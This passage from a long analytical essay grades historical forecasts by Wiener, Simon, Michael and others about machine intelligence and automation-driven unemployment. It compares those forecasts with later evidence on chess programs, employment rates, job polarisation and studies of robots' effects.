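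The eventual solution was to stop writing the rules. Programmers show a neural network many examples, and it adjusts millions of internal connections until its answers are mostly right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested something like this in the early 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes his view that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Shannon warned that such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent. Neural networks became good enough for everyday use in the 2010s, once there were enough data and computing power to train large ones.

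### Chess and the list of 1957

The most successful dated forecast of machine thought came from some of Wiener's friends who were working on the problem. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that they expected machines to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He added that he was no chess expert and would not make such a prediction himself. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, earned the United States Chess Federation's master title in 1983, 23 years after the paper, which gives a delay ratio of 0.9. The wide range made the forecast easier to meet.

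Wiener's account of the present was less reliable than his friends' forecast. He wrote that machines already played "a fair amateur game" of chess. Five years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus stated that no chess program could play even amateur chess. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) describes that remark as true at the time. Wiener did see why chess was harder than checkers. The opening, middle and end need different strategies, so a program that weighs moves the same way throughout will play parts of the game badly.

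Simon and Allen Newell were far bolder. Simon (1998) explained in an email that their famous list of predictions, often dated to 1958, came from a 1957 meeting of operations researchers and appeared in print the following year. The ten-year deadline for the whole list was therefore 1967. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints the four predictions and much of the lecture around them. Simon warned in the lecture that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, for instance, and another could find proofs in logic.

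Their first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the ratio is exactly 4. Langlois notes that Simon had already conceded an error of that size in a 1994 interview. Simon also claimed there that all his other predictions had come true, which overstated his record.

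The second prediction, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, missed its date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, the ratio is 3.9. Many mathematicians would set a higher bar. A stricter standard puts the date at 2026, by which time AI systems were settling famous open problems, and the ratio at 6.9.

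The third prediction, that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, has to be set aside because its accuracy depends on which critics one asks. In 1957 Simon already had "a competent judge" who found one computer's compositions interesting, while other listeners remain unconvinced by anything a computer has composed since.

The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs. It was right about the direction of change but wrong about its extent and timing. Psychologists did begin to describe the mind as a processor of information, and some wrote programs as theories, but most theories of personality, child development or mental illness never took that form.

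### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks, like many others, dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, and the surrounding passage supports him. In it, Simon mentioned that he had no time to present in detail an analysis of the jobs people would hold twenty years later. His 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation contains such an analysis and looks ahead to 1985. His 1965 book reprinted earlier lectures, so the twenty years run from 1960 and end in 1980.

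Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate how extreme the forecast was, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. That means humans would be relatively better at those jobs, even if machines were better at everything. Simon's example was a computer that does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but takes dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer. The company would use it for the arithmetic and keep the stenographers. Simon therefore did not expect machines to do all the work. But the forecast he put a date on was about what machines would be able to do, and the example doesn't weaken it.

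The 1960 forecast was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They could not in 1980 and still cannot in late 2026, after 66 years, or 3.3 times the forecast period so far. They can now do a large share of desk work and a much smaller share of manual work. If that amounts to about half of everything people do, which is only a guess, the forecast was partly right about the size of the change.

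In his 1960 essay, Simon wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling within the next decade, but that replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further off. The first forecast was far too early. Looking back in 2002, Langlois thought machines might or might not have met it yet, depending on what counts as duplicating. It is hard to put the date before the mid-2020s, which makes the ratio of actual to predicted time about 6.5. Simon was right that the brain's work would be duplicated before the body's, at a time when Wiener hoped a few lugs and paint spots would be enough for machines to replace hands.

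Michael's 1962 forecast was less demanding. He expected that within two decades, by 1982, machines in ordinary use would think originally about as well as most "middle-level people" whose jobs call for thought. General-purpose language models that could draft a report, analyse a set of figures or suggest a plan at roughly that level went on public sale in 2023. Someone who also expects them to be dependable might choose 2026. The ratio of actual to predicted time is between 3.0 and 3.2.

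Some opinions at the time were better judged. Shannon wrote in 1963 that computers would eventually handle many low-level decisions, but that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Wiener was cautious in 1960. He refused to name the exact level at which the brain beats the machine, but expected that there would be one "for a long time at least", and this has held for more than six decades.

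### Robots and AI in late 2026

Factory robots are still spreading more than sixty years after the first Unimate. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

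AI systems have meanwhile moved ahead of robots, much as Simon expected. The strongest can often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. No robot on sale can yet walk into an unfamiliar house and fix the plumbing.

| Claim | Direction | Size | Date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New control tools come into their own in 10–20 years (Wiener, 1950) | Hit | No mark | Partial hit | 1.5 |
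| Automatic age within five years of a new great war (Wiener, 1954) | No mark | No mark | No mark | – |
| Factories without employees (Wiener, 1949) | Hit | No mark | No mark | – |
| Automatic car assembly line (Wiener, 1949) | Hit | Miss | No mark | – |
| Control computers for a few thousand dollars (Wiener, 1954) | Hit | Hit | No mark | – |
| Programming a minor, largely one-time cost (Wiener, 1954) | Miss | No mark | No mark | – |
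| Sensing already solved (Wiener, 1954) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside | – |
| No judgement-replacing machines in small shops and garages (Wiener, 1954) | Miss | No mark | No mark | – |
| Brain stays ahead at some level for a long time (Wiener, 1960) | Hit | No mark | No mark | – |
| Master chess in 10–25 years (Wiener's friends, 1960) | Hit | No mark | Hit | 0.9 |
| World chess champion in 10 years (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Hit | No mark | Miss | 4.0 |
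| Important new theorem in 10 years (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Hit | No mark | Miss | 3.9–6.9 |
| Music of aesthetic value in 10 years (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside | – |
| Most psychological theories as programs in 10 years (Simon and Newell, 1957) | Hit | Miss | Miss | Not reached |
| Brain's problem-solving duplicated in 10 years (Simon, 1960) | Hit | No mark | Miss | About 6.5 |
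| Eyes, hands and legs take longer than the brain (Simon, 1960) | Hit | No mark | No mark | – |
| Any human work in 20 years (Simon, 1960) | Hit | Partial hit | Miss | Over 3.3 |
| Middle-level thinking in 20 years (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | Miss | 3.0–3.2 |

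## Did automation cause mass unemployment?

Automatic machinery reached factories later than Wiener expected and has not caused the mass unemployment he predicted. The US unemployment rate was 5.3% in 1950, when he warned of a depression worse than that of the 1930s. It was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One step in his argument has proved false, but machines far more capable than those of 1950 could still make it true.

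### The slave-labour argument

Wiener thought that the first industrial revolution had mainly replaced people and animals as sources of power. By 1950 a labourer with a pick and shovel could do little more than tidy up after the bulldozer, and a man with only his strength to sell had nothing worth buying. Control machinery would do the same to simple judgement, in offices as well as on the factory floor. From there the argument runs as follows:

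1. An automatic machine is the exact economic equivalent of a slave, whatever it may or may not feel.
2. Workers who compete with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slave labour.
3. Manufacturers will install the machines wherever they promise an immediate profit, whatever the long-run damage.
4. Unemployment will therefore be far worse than in the 1930s, and the depression will ruin many industries, possibly including those that automated.

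Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves is partly right, because a machine earns no wages and its owner pays only to buy it and keep it running. But a slave can do any work that a free labourer can, so a free labourer who changes jobs may still have to compete with slaves. A control computer of 1950 could not do the jobs that a laid-off machinist might take in a school, a hospital or a repair shop, so Wiener was wrong to apply the terms of competing with a machine to the whole labour market.

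He based his view of manufacturers on the history of lumber and mining, where he thought companies had taken all the profit and left the public with the damage. He pointed out that a manufacturer could profit quickly from automation and get out before the crash. But the search for a quick profit could also slow automation. According to an essay in The American Interest, American companies had plenty of labour and were reluctant to buy the first industrial robots, which were costly and unproven. The United States had only about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s.

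The last step requires spending to fall. If laid-off workers stop buying, even an automated factory loses customers, which is presumably how Wiener thought the depression could ruin the industries that caused it. Spending did collapse in the 1930s, for other reasons. But the wages that a manufacturer saves go to customers as lower prices, to the remaining workers as higher pay or to the owners as profit, and whoever gets the money can spend it on things that other people make. A depression follows only if much of the money goes unspent and the government does not make up the difference.

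### Unemployment and employment since 1950

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so a fair test also needs the employment-to-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job.

| Period | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3% | 56.1% |
| 1960 | 5.5% | 56.1% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 57.8% |
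| 2000 | 4.0% | 64.4% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 58.5% |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 59.3% |

Unemployment averaged about 5.7% from 1950 to 2025, slightly less than in 1949. Automation did not start the rises that peaked in 1982, 2010 and 2020. The 1982 peak followed the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation, and the 2010 peak followed a banking crisis. The highest monthly rate was 14.8% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses. That was well below the 24.9% of 1933, and the rate was back under 7% by the end of 2020.

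The latest figures show a weaker labour market than the 4% unemployment rate suggests. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the employment ratio at 59.3%, the same as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported for October and still about three percentage points higher than in 1950.

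The ratio does not show how much the balance of men and women in work has changed. About four in five men had a job in 1950 and fewer than two in three do now, while the share of women with a job has risen from about a third to more than half. Men's employment fell partly because they spend longer in education and retirement. Automation may explain another part of the fall, but if machines had made human labour worthless, tens of millions of women would not have moved into paid work.

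Factory jobs come closest to what Wiener described. They grew for almost thirty years after his warning, from about 14 million in 1950 to a peak of about 19.5 million in 1979, and then fell to about 11.5 million in early 2010. Between 1979 and 2007, factory output roughly doubled while factory jobs fell by more than a quarter. Machines were not the only reason, and The American Interest notes that some economists blame trade and outsourcing for most of the lost jobs. The national employment ratio rose from 59.9% in 1979 to 63.0% in 2007, so other employers more than made up for the lost factory jobs.

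### Gulick's 7.5 million

At the Manhattan dinner where Wiener gave his warning, Luther Gulick forecast that machines would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. According to Time, he thought a national emergency could greatly speed this up.

The figure was far too high as a forecast of joblessness, but Gulick may have meant only that machines would take over the jobs. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a report to President Johnson by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, states that output per hour in manufacturing rose by about 2.6% a year after the war. Over ten years that compounds to 29%, so a factory making the same amount in 1960 as in 1950 would have needed about 23% fewer hours. With 14 million people in manufacturing, that is equivalent to about 3.2 million jobs. This is less than half of Gulick's number, even though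 it includes all gains from better training, better layout and ordinary machinery as well as automation.

Automation also displaced few office workers. The sociologist Daniel Bell, in *The Bogey of Automation*, a 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, cited a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten federal agencies. He thought no industry had used automation more heavily than the government in recent years. Over three years, computers had displaced 1,628 of these employees, or about one in 800, and no more than 2% of the displaced had lost their jobs, because the government was growing and could find them other work. Gulick's forecast was therefore too high however one reads it, but whether the change he predicted happened at all depends on what he meant by "replaced".

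Gulick also said that machines could replace 78.4% of the men in larger factories. This claim has to be set aside because it has no date and its meaning is unclear. American factories now use less than a quarter of the labour per unit of output that they used in 1950, which is roughly the reduction he described, but this took many decades and every kind of improvement, and most of the saving went into making more goods. If he meant that machines could already do the work of nearly four-fifths of the men in large factories, he badly overestimated what the machines of 1950 could see and handle.

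### The Triple Revolution memorandum

By early 1964, American unemployment had been above 5% for more than six years. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution blamed machines that were improving faster than many people could keep up. A long-lasting machine could cost as little as a third of one year's wages for the worker it replaced. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count, which left out the many who had stopped looking.

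The committee also expected productivity, meaning output per hour of work, to rise even faster than in the previous three years, when growth had averaged more than 3.5%. Three years was a short period on which to base a forecast, and productivity often jumps when an economy comes out of a recession, as the American economy did in 1961, because companies sell more before they hire more. Bell pointed out that much of the apparent postwar acceleration came from farming, where output per hour had risen by 5.7% a year as underemployed workers left for the factories.

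Productivity in nonfarm businesses grew by an average of about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and little more than 1% a year for the rest of the 1970s. Growth recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s but never stayed above 3.5%. The slowdown also counts against the committee's theory of unemployment. Unemployment averaged about 4.8% from 1948 to 1973, when productivity rose quickly, and about 6.9% from 1974 to 1995, when productivity mostly rose slowly. Oil prices and the fight against inflation explain much of the difference, but if machines had been replacing workers faster than new jobs appeared, unemployment should have been higher when productivity was rising quickly.

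The committee calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The committee expected no significant private job creation in the coming years if cybernation proved as effective in services as many authorities thought. Private payrolls instead grew from about 48.7 million people in 1964 to 58.2 million in 1969, and factories accounted for more than two million of the increase. The forecast was still wrong after computers spread through banks, insurance offices, telephone exchanges and shops, because private payrolls grew to more than 130 million by the mid-2020s.

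The telephone industry had already shown how this could happen. Bell remarked that without the dial system it would need to employ every woman in the United States. Automatic switching removed the need for an operator on each call, but it also made calls cheap enough that people made vastly more of them.

The committee's bleakest forecast was that Black unemployment would not fall substantially. It called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". Official statistics of the time grouped Black workers with other non-white workers, and the group's unemployment rate fell from almost 10% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969. This fall was substantial, so the forecast was wrong. However, the rate rose again in the 1970s, and Black unemployment did not settle below the 1964 level until the late 1990s. The committee was right that Black workers were about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed,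 and this remained true in 1969 and for decades afterwards.

Finally, the committee thought the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and proposed that the government give every family an adequate income as a right. A job has since become a more common source of income for people of working age. About two-thirds of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in 1964, and about four-fifths did in 2025. Government benefits have also grown, from about 7% of Americans' personal income in the mid-1960s to nearly a fifth, but the growth has gone mostly on pensions and medical care, whereas the committee was talking about people whom machines had pushed out of work.

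### Weak spending or capable machines?

Economists such as Robert Solow of MIT instead attributed the unemployment of the early 1960s to too little spending by people, companies and the government. Solow and Bell sat on the National Commission, which Congress set up in August 1964. Its other members included Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM, and it reported in February 1966.

The National Commission said that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It thought technology often displaced particular workers, but that the general level of unemployment depended mainly on total spending. If each worker produces 2.8% more every year and the labour force grows by 1.9%, the economy can produce about 4.7% more each year, or about 4.4% after allowing for the 0.3% annual fall in working hours at the time. If purchases grow by that much, unemployment stays the same. If they grow more slowly, unemployment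 rises, even if there is nothing wrong with the technology.

Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the increase in unemployment. After 1960, growth rose to more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

The Ad Hoc Committee knew this argument and rejected it, writing that raising demand fast enough had proved impossible and would become harder every year. But Johnson had signed a large tax cut a few weeks earlier, and unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress set up the Commission to 4.0% when the Commission finished its report.

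One of the memorandum's signatories objected, in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, that growth had brought no new jobs for the displaced, young and unskilled workers who needed them most. The Commission's figures for 1965 contradict this, at least for people with little schooling. Unemployment fell that year from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of education or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best and move down the line when they need more people. If machines had made the least educated workers unemployable, employers would have stopped before reaching them.

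Donald Michael raised a better objection in a November 1965 letter to The New York Review of Books. He accepted that a war could produce full employment but doubted that the American economy could achieve it in peacetime. The Vietnam War did help push unemployment down to 3.5% in 1969. But unemployment was also low in 2000 (4.0%) and 2023 (3.6%), when military spending was only about 3% of national output. The Ad Hoc Committee had put military and space spending together at 10% in 1964.

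Michael also distinguished his own view from the committee's. He had predicted that cybernation would "disrupt" the whole labour market in ten to twenty years, and said he had deliberately not written "unemploy". He argued that national averages hide what happens to particular workers. That is a fair point, but "disrupt" could mean anything from losing a job to learning a new filing system, so his forecast is too vague to grade.

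### Reuther, Simon and the Commission's own forecasts

Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written in 1949, never adopted Wiener's view that disaster was certain. According to The American Interest, he and other union leaders saw automation as more of a blessing than a curse because it would remove the dirtiest jobs and create new ones. He bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. As factory jobs disappeared, he put more emphasis on retraining and aid for distressed towns. He and other members of the Commission attached a comment to its report, agreeing with most of the analysis but complaining that it lacked urgency. They argued that the problems of the next decade could be solved economically and that the real obstacles were political. That judgement has held up well for the 1960s.

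Herbert Simon was more optimistic. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he answered the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had reviewed his book on automation. Simon pointed out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs, and he expected markets to keep making most of the adjustments. He was right that automation would not cause lasting mass unemployment, although the rate was 7% in 1986, a year he had singled out in the letter.

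Simon's forecasts of income were much less accurate. He expected the average to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Akst explains in *Automation Anxiety* that these were family incomes in 1966 dollars and that Simon assumed growth of 3% a year. Doubling in twenty years actually takes about 3.5%. Average family income was a little over $8,000 in 1966. Adjusted for consumer prices, it was about $10,300 in 1986 and $12,400 in 2006. Incomes rose, but by less than half as much as Simon predicted for either year.

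Heilbroner had worried that people would be unable to spend so much money. Simon replied that he had great respect for people's ability to think of ways, but incomes have not yet grown enough to test this. Simon was wrong about income for the same reason that the Ad Hoc Committee was wrong about productivity. Both expected the fast growth of the early postwar decades to continue, though they drew opposite conclusions about jobs.

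The Commission was more careful. It did not expect productivity growth over the next decade to run much above the postwar average of 2.8% a year, and it was right. It also projected that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975 if the government held unemployment at 3%. The actual number was about 85.8 million, which is close, but unemployment was 8.5%, so this report does not score the projection.

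The Commission had declared that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be to blame. The economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966, complained that this diagnosis made the Commission's cure true by definition. He also asked how a government could stop extra spending from simply raising wages and prices, a question he said the report did not address. In 1975 the United States had both 8.5% unemployment and 9% inflation. The Commission was right that automation was not the cause of unemployment in its own time, but it was too confident that governments could control the unemployment rate.

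### Hot dogs, buns and the missing workers

Good management of spending keeps up the total number of jobs, but it does not explain where the new ones come from. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (Sinick, 2013) quotes an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which 30 workers make hot dogs in buns. Each hot dog takes one person two days to make, and each bun takes one day. With 20 people on hot dogs and 10 on buns, they make ten complete hot dogs a day.

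A new machine then halves the labor needed to make a hot dog. If customers still want only 10 hot dogs, the business needs 10 people to make them and 10 to make the buns. The other 10 people, a third of the workforce, have nothing to do, which is the outcome Wiener feared.

But a hot dog in a bun now takes two days' work instead of three, so its price can fall by a third. If customers respond by buying 15, all thirty people have jobs again:

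| | Hot dogs in buns per day | Workers on hot dogs | Workers on buns | Out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| After, with sales unchanged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After, with lower prices and higher sales | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Five people still have to move from making hot dogs to making buns. If the bakery is in another town or will not hire them, they may be out of work for a long time, even though the total number of jobs is unchanged.

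The bakers gain even though they don't use the new machine. A day's work on buns used to buy a third of a hot dog in a bun, and now it buys half of one. When a machine makes one part of a product cheap, the parts that still require human work become worth more. Wiener's bulldozer had the same effect. It ruined the market for shovelling, but a day spent driving it was worth far more than a day of shovelling had been.

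Suppose, however, that people get tired of hot dogs and will not eat more than 12 a day. Making those takes 24 workers, which frees the other six to make something new, such as mustard. American farming roughly followed this pattern. The Commission reported that output per hour on farms had risen by 5.7% a year since the war, while farm output rose by only 1.4%, because people can eat only so much. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Over the same period, the share of professional and technical workers in the labour force nearly doubled. Some of the growing occupations, such as electronics technician, came from new technology, while others, such as schoolteacher and bartender, had little to do with it. Many of the people who left the land did badly, and the Commission wrote that too many had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto,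 but this did not amount to mass unemployment.

### When Wiener's argument would work

The thirty workers are safe only because the machine cannot bake. Suppose machines could make the buns, the mustard and anything else people might turn to, at a total cost of $10 a day each, while a person needs $40 a day to live. No employer would then pay a worker more than $10 a day. Changing jobs would not help, because the next employer could use the same machine. Only then would the machine be equivalent to the slave in Wiener's comparison.

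Two other conditions must hold. First, manufacturers must be able to build as many machines as anyone wants, because while machines are scarce their owners will use them where they help most and leave the rest of the work to people. Second, the cost of living must not fall as fast as wages. Cheap machines would make many goods cheap, but food and housing need land, and the owners of machines might outbid ordinary people for it. If wages could fall freely, the result might be very low pay. With a minimum wage or decent unemployment benefits, the result would be unemployment.

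Leontief illustrated this with horses. About twenty million worked in the United States in 1910, after decades in which their numbers had risen and their working hours had shortened. A 1907 commission on the future of horses could have projected those trends and recommended more spending on whatever horses produce. But no amount of government spending would have kept horses in work, because the car, the truck and the tractor took over nearly everything a horse could do. By 1960 only about three million horses were left.

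Leontief did not think that people would share the horses' fate, because people vote. He added that any horse that owned shares or valuable land would have prospered after losing its job. He therefore thought the important issue was how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of the machines. He noted that the English economist David Ricardo had come to a similar worry in 1821, after first believing that machinery would benefit everyone.

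In an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, Sinick concluded that Wiener's forecast looked naive, at least in hindsight. He thought Wiener had relied on a single argument that seemed strong, instead of studying the effects of earlier inventions and asking why other people were not worried. The criticism seems fair, because Wiener called the coming unemployment "perfectly clear" even though he wrote that the timing of the new machines was largely an economic matter, on which he was not an expert.

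A commenter replied to Sinick that events had not refuted Wiener, because Wiener was writing about a revolution that devalued the human brain, and machines had so far mostly devalued human limbs. The commenter added that if Wiener expected this revolution soon, he was wrong about the speed of AI but right about the economics. Sinick answered that Wiener had approached the unions in his own day, which suggested a short timescale. The commenter had looked for a date in Wiener's writings and found none.

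Both have a point, because Wiener made two different claims. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that once the second industrial revolution was complete, an average person would have nothing to sell that was worth buying. That condition still hasn't been met in 2026, because machines still can't do much manual work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), however, he linked the depression to the automatic factory itself and to the years when industry was installing it. His letter to Reuther, which the commenter had evidently not seen, put the crisis ten to twenty years away. Industry did install the machines, but the depression did not follow, so the reply's defence works only for the 1948 claim.

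| Claim | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person has nothing to sell once machines replace ordinary judgement (Wiener, 1948) | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| Automatic machines cause a depression worse than the 1930s (Wiener, 1950) | Miss | Miss | No mark |
| Machines can replace 78.4% of men in larger factories (Gulick, about 1950) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| 7.5 million workers replaced in ten years (Gulick, about 1950) | Set aside | Miss | Set aside |
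| Productivity growth speeds up from now on (Ad Hoc Committee, 1964) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
| No significant private job creation (Ad Hoc Committee, 1964) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
| No substantial fall in Black unemployment (Ad Hoc Committee, 1964) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
| Link between jobs and incomes breaks (Ad Hoc Committee, 1964) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
| Whole labour market disrupted in 10–20 years (Michael, 1965) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
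| No lasting mass unemployment from automation (Simon, 1966) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Average family income of $14,000 in 1986 (Simon, 1966) | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Average family income of $28,000 in 2006 (Simon, 1966) | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Productivity growth not much above 2.8% a year to 1975 (National Commission, 1966) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
| 88.7 million people in work in 1975 if unemployment is 3% (National Commission, 1966) | No mark | No mark | No mark |

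## Which workers lost, and were they the ones forecast?

Total employment can stay steady while particular groups of workers suffer heavy losses. Wiener and Michael both predicted which workers would be hurt. Wiener was much more accurate about this than about mass unemployment, while Michael was badly wrong about several occupations.

### The jobs they expected to go

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener predicted that the new machines would make human thinking worth less, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive, much as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first industrial revolution. By 1954 he was forecasting an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought office workers would be no safer, because the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar work.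 He made exceptions for much farm work and for the corner grocery and garage.

Michael named more occupations in 1962. His report covered about the next twenty years, so 1982 is a fair deadline for the forecasts he didn't date. He noted that 50 statisticians had done the Census Bureau's tabulations in 1960, a job that took 4,100 people in 1950. He expected routine office jobs to disappear, shops to need fewer and fewer sales clerks, and computers that could identify fingerprints to replace bank tellers. He therefore thought service industries couldn't employ the people factories no longer needed, and that only professionals, who already worked 60 hours a week, would have more than enough to do.

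### What happened to those jobs

Michael also mentioned that automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. The economist James Bessen later traced the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator.

Repetitive factory work shrank but did not disappear. American factories had about 12 million production workers in 1950 and about 9 million in the mid-2020s, many of whom still repeat one task all day. Wiener was right about the direction, but the number fell by only about a quarter, and not abruptly. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman defended his unemployment forecast in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), arguing in part that manufacturing jobs were vanishing faster than in the Great Depression. Losses in manufacturing are evidence about which workers lost, but they are weak evidence about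 total employment. When the article appeared, factory jobs had also been recovering slowly since 2010.

Clerical workers made up about 15% of employed Americans in 1960, 18% in 1980 and 10% in the mid-2020s. The share was near its peak at Michael's deadline and did not fall below its 1960 level until the 1990s. Michael was right that it would fall. He had allowed twenty years, and the decline came less than twenty years after his deadline, but by the mid-2020s the share had dropped by a third from its 1960 level rather than disappearing.

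Retail still provides about a tenth of American payroll jobs, as it did in 1962. Self-service changed what shop staff do, but people bought enough extra goods to keep them employed. Something similar happened in banks. Michael was right that computers would match fingerprints, which police forces' computers could do by the early 1980s, but he was wrong about bank tellers. According to Bessen, cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in a typical city branch from about 20 in the late 1980s to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more of them. Teller numbers have dropped steeply since about 2010, but there are still more tellers than when Michael wrote.

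Michael correctly expected professionals to stay overworked. In the late 1970s low-paid American men were more likely than the best-paid to work very long weeks, and by the mid-2000s the reverse was true. But he also thought the country might need only moderately more professionals once computers had taken over legal searches and medical diagnosis. Lawyers began searching by computer in the 1970s, yet their numbers more than doubled between 1970 and 1990.

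Wiener's exceptions also fared unevenly. Computers did reach the corner garage, but mechanics who use code scanners still have jobs, so the arrival of a machine is poor evidence that a worker has lost. Wiener thought varied crops, ground and weather would protect farm labourers from the full pressure of automatic machinery. That claim has to be set aside because it is unclear which machines he meant. If he included tractors and cotton-picking machines, he was wrong, since farm work lost a larger share of its workers than almost any other large occupation. If he meant only machines that replace judgement, he was mostly right, because people still pick strawberries by hand.

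### Why bookkeepers lost more than cleaners

Wiener ranked jobs by the level of judgement they required and expected machines to take the lowest first. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed instead that computers replace workers in routine tasks, meaning those for which someone can write down the rules. A computer can follow such rules cheaply, whether the task is posting invoices or guiding a cutting tool.

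That leaves two kinds of work for people. One is analysing, persuading and managing, which usually requires a degree. Computers make people in these jobs more productive by making information easier to get. The other is physical or personal work in changing surroundings, such as cleaning a hotel room or bathing a patient. It requires little formal schooling, but nobody could write the rules a computer would need to do it.

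Routine jobs tended to pay mid-range wages. As they declined, employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Many people without degrees who would once have worked in factories or typing pools took lower-paid service jobs instead. Michael had doubted that services could absorb these workers, but low pay proved a bigger problem than a shortage of jobs. Health care and social assistance alone now employ more than 22 million Americans.

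In a survey of research on automation, the economist Pascual Restrepo reports a significant shift away from routine jobs in both factories and offices over forty years. This supports Wiener's forecast that machines would replace both manual and office work, and his emphasis on routine decisions. He was wrong to suppose that people of "mediocre attainments or less" would all be in the same position. A cleaner usually has less schooling than a bookkeeper, yet computers could do the bookkeeper's work decades before any machine could tidy a bedroom.

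### Robots, wages and men without work

*Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, is the best-known attempt to measure the damage from one kind of automation, robots. They compared American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and how fast those industries adopted robots, using European adoption to filter out causes specific to the United States. The most exposed zones had not followed different trends before 1990, and the effect of robots was distinct from the effects of offshoring and imports from China and Mexico.

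An early version of the paper estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. According to MIT Sloan, the published estimates were 0.2 points and 0.42%, equivalent to about 400,000 lost jobs. Men's employment seemed to suffer more than women's, Fitzgerald (2017) writes in *This is the impact robots are having in jobs in the US*.

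These are serious losses for the towns concerned, but 400,000 jobs is only about 0.3% of American employment. That total also depends on a model, because comparing zones shows only how much worse robot-heavy places did than others. The economists had to estimate separately how much cheaper goods helped everyone else. Critics argued that there was no basis for blaming automation for overall joblessness or stagnant wages, and instead blamed policies that had shifted power away from workers. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany, which uses more robots per worker than the United States, and found that new service jobs offset the factory jobs lost. Young people entering the labour market bore much of the adjustment there, because factories hired fewer of them.

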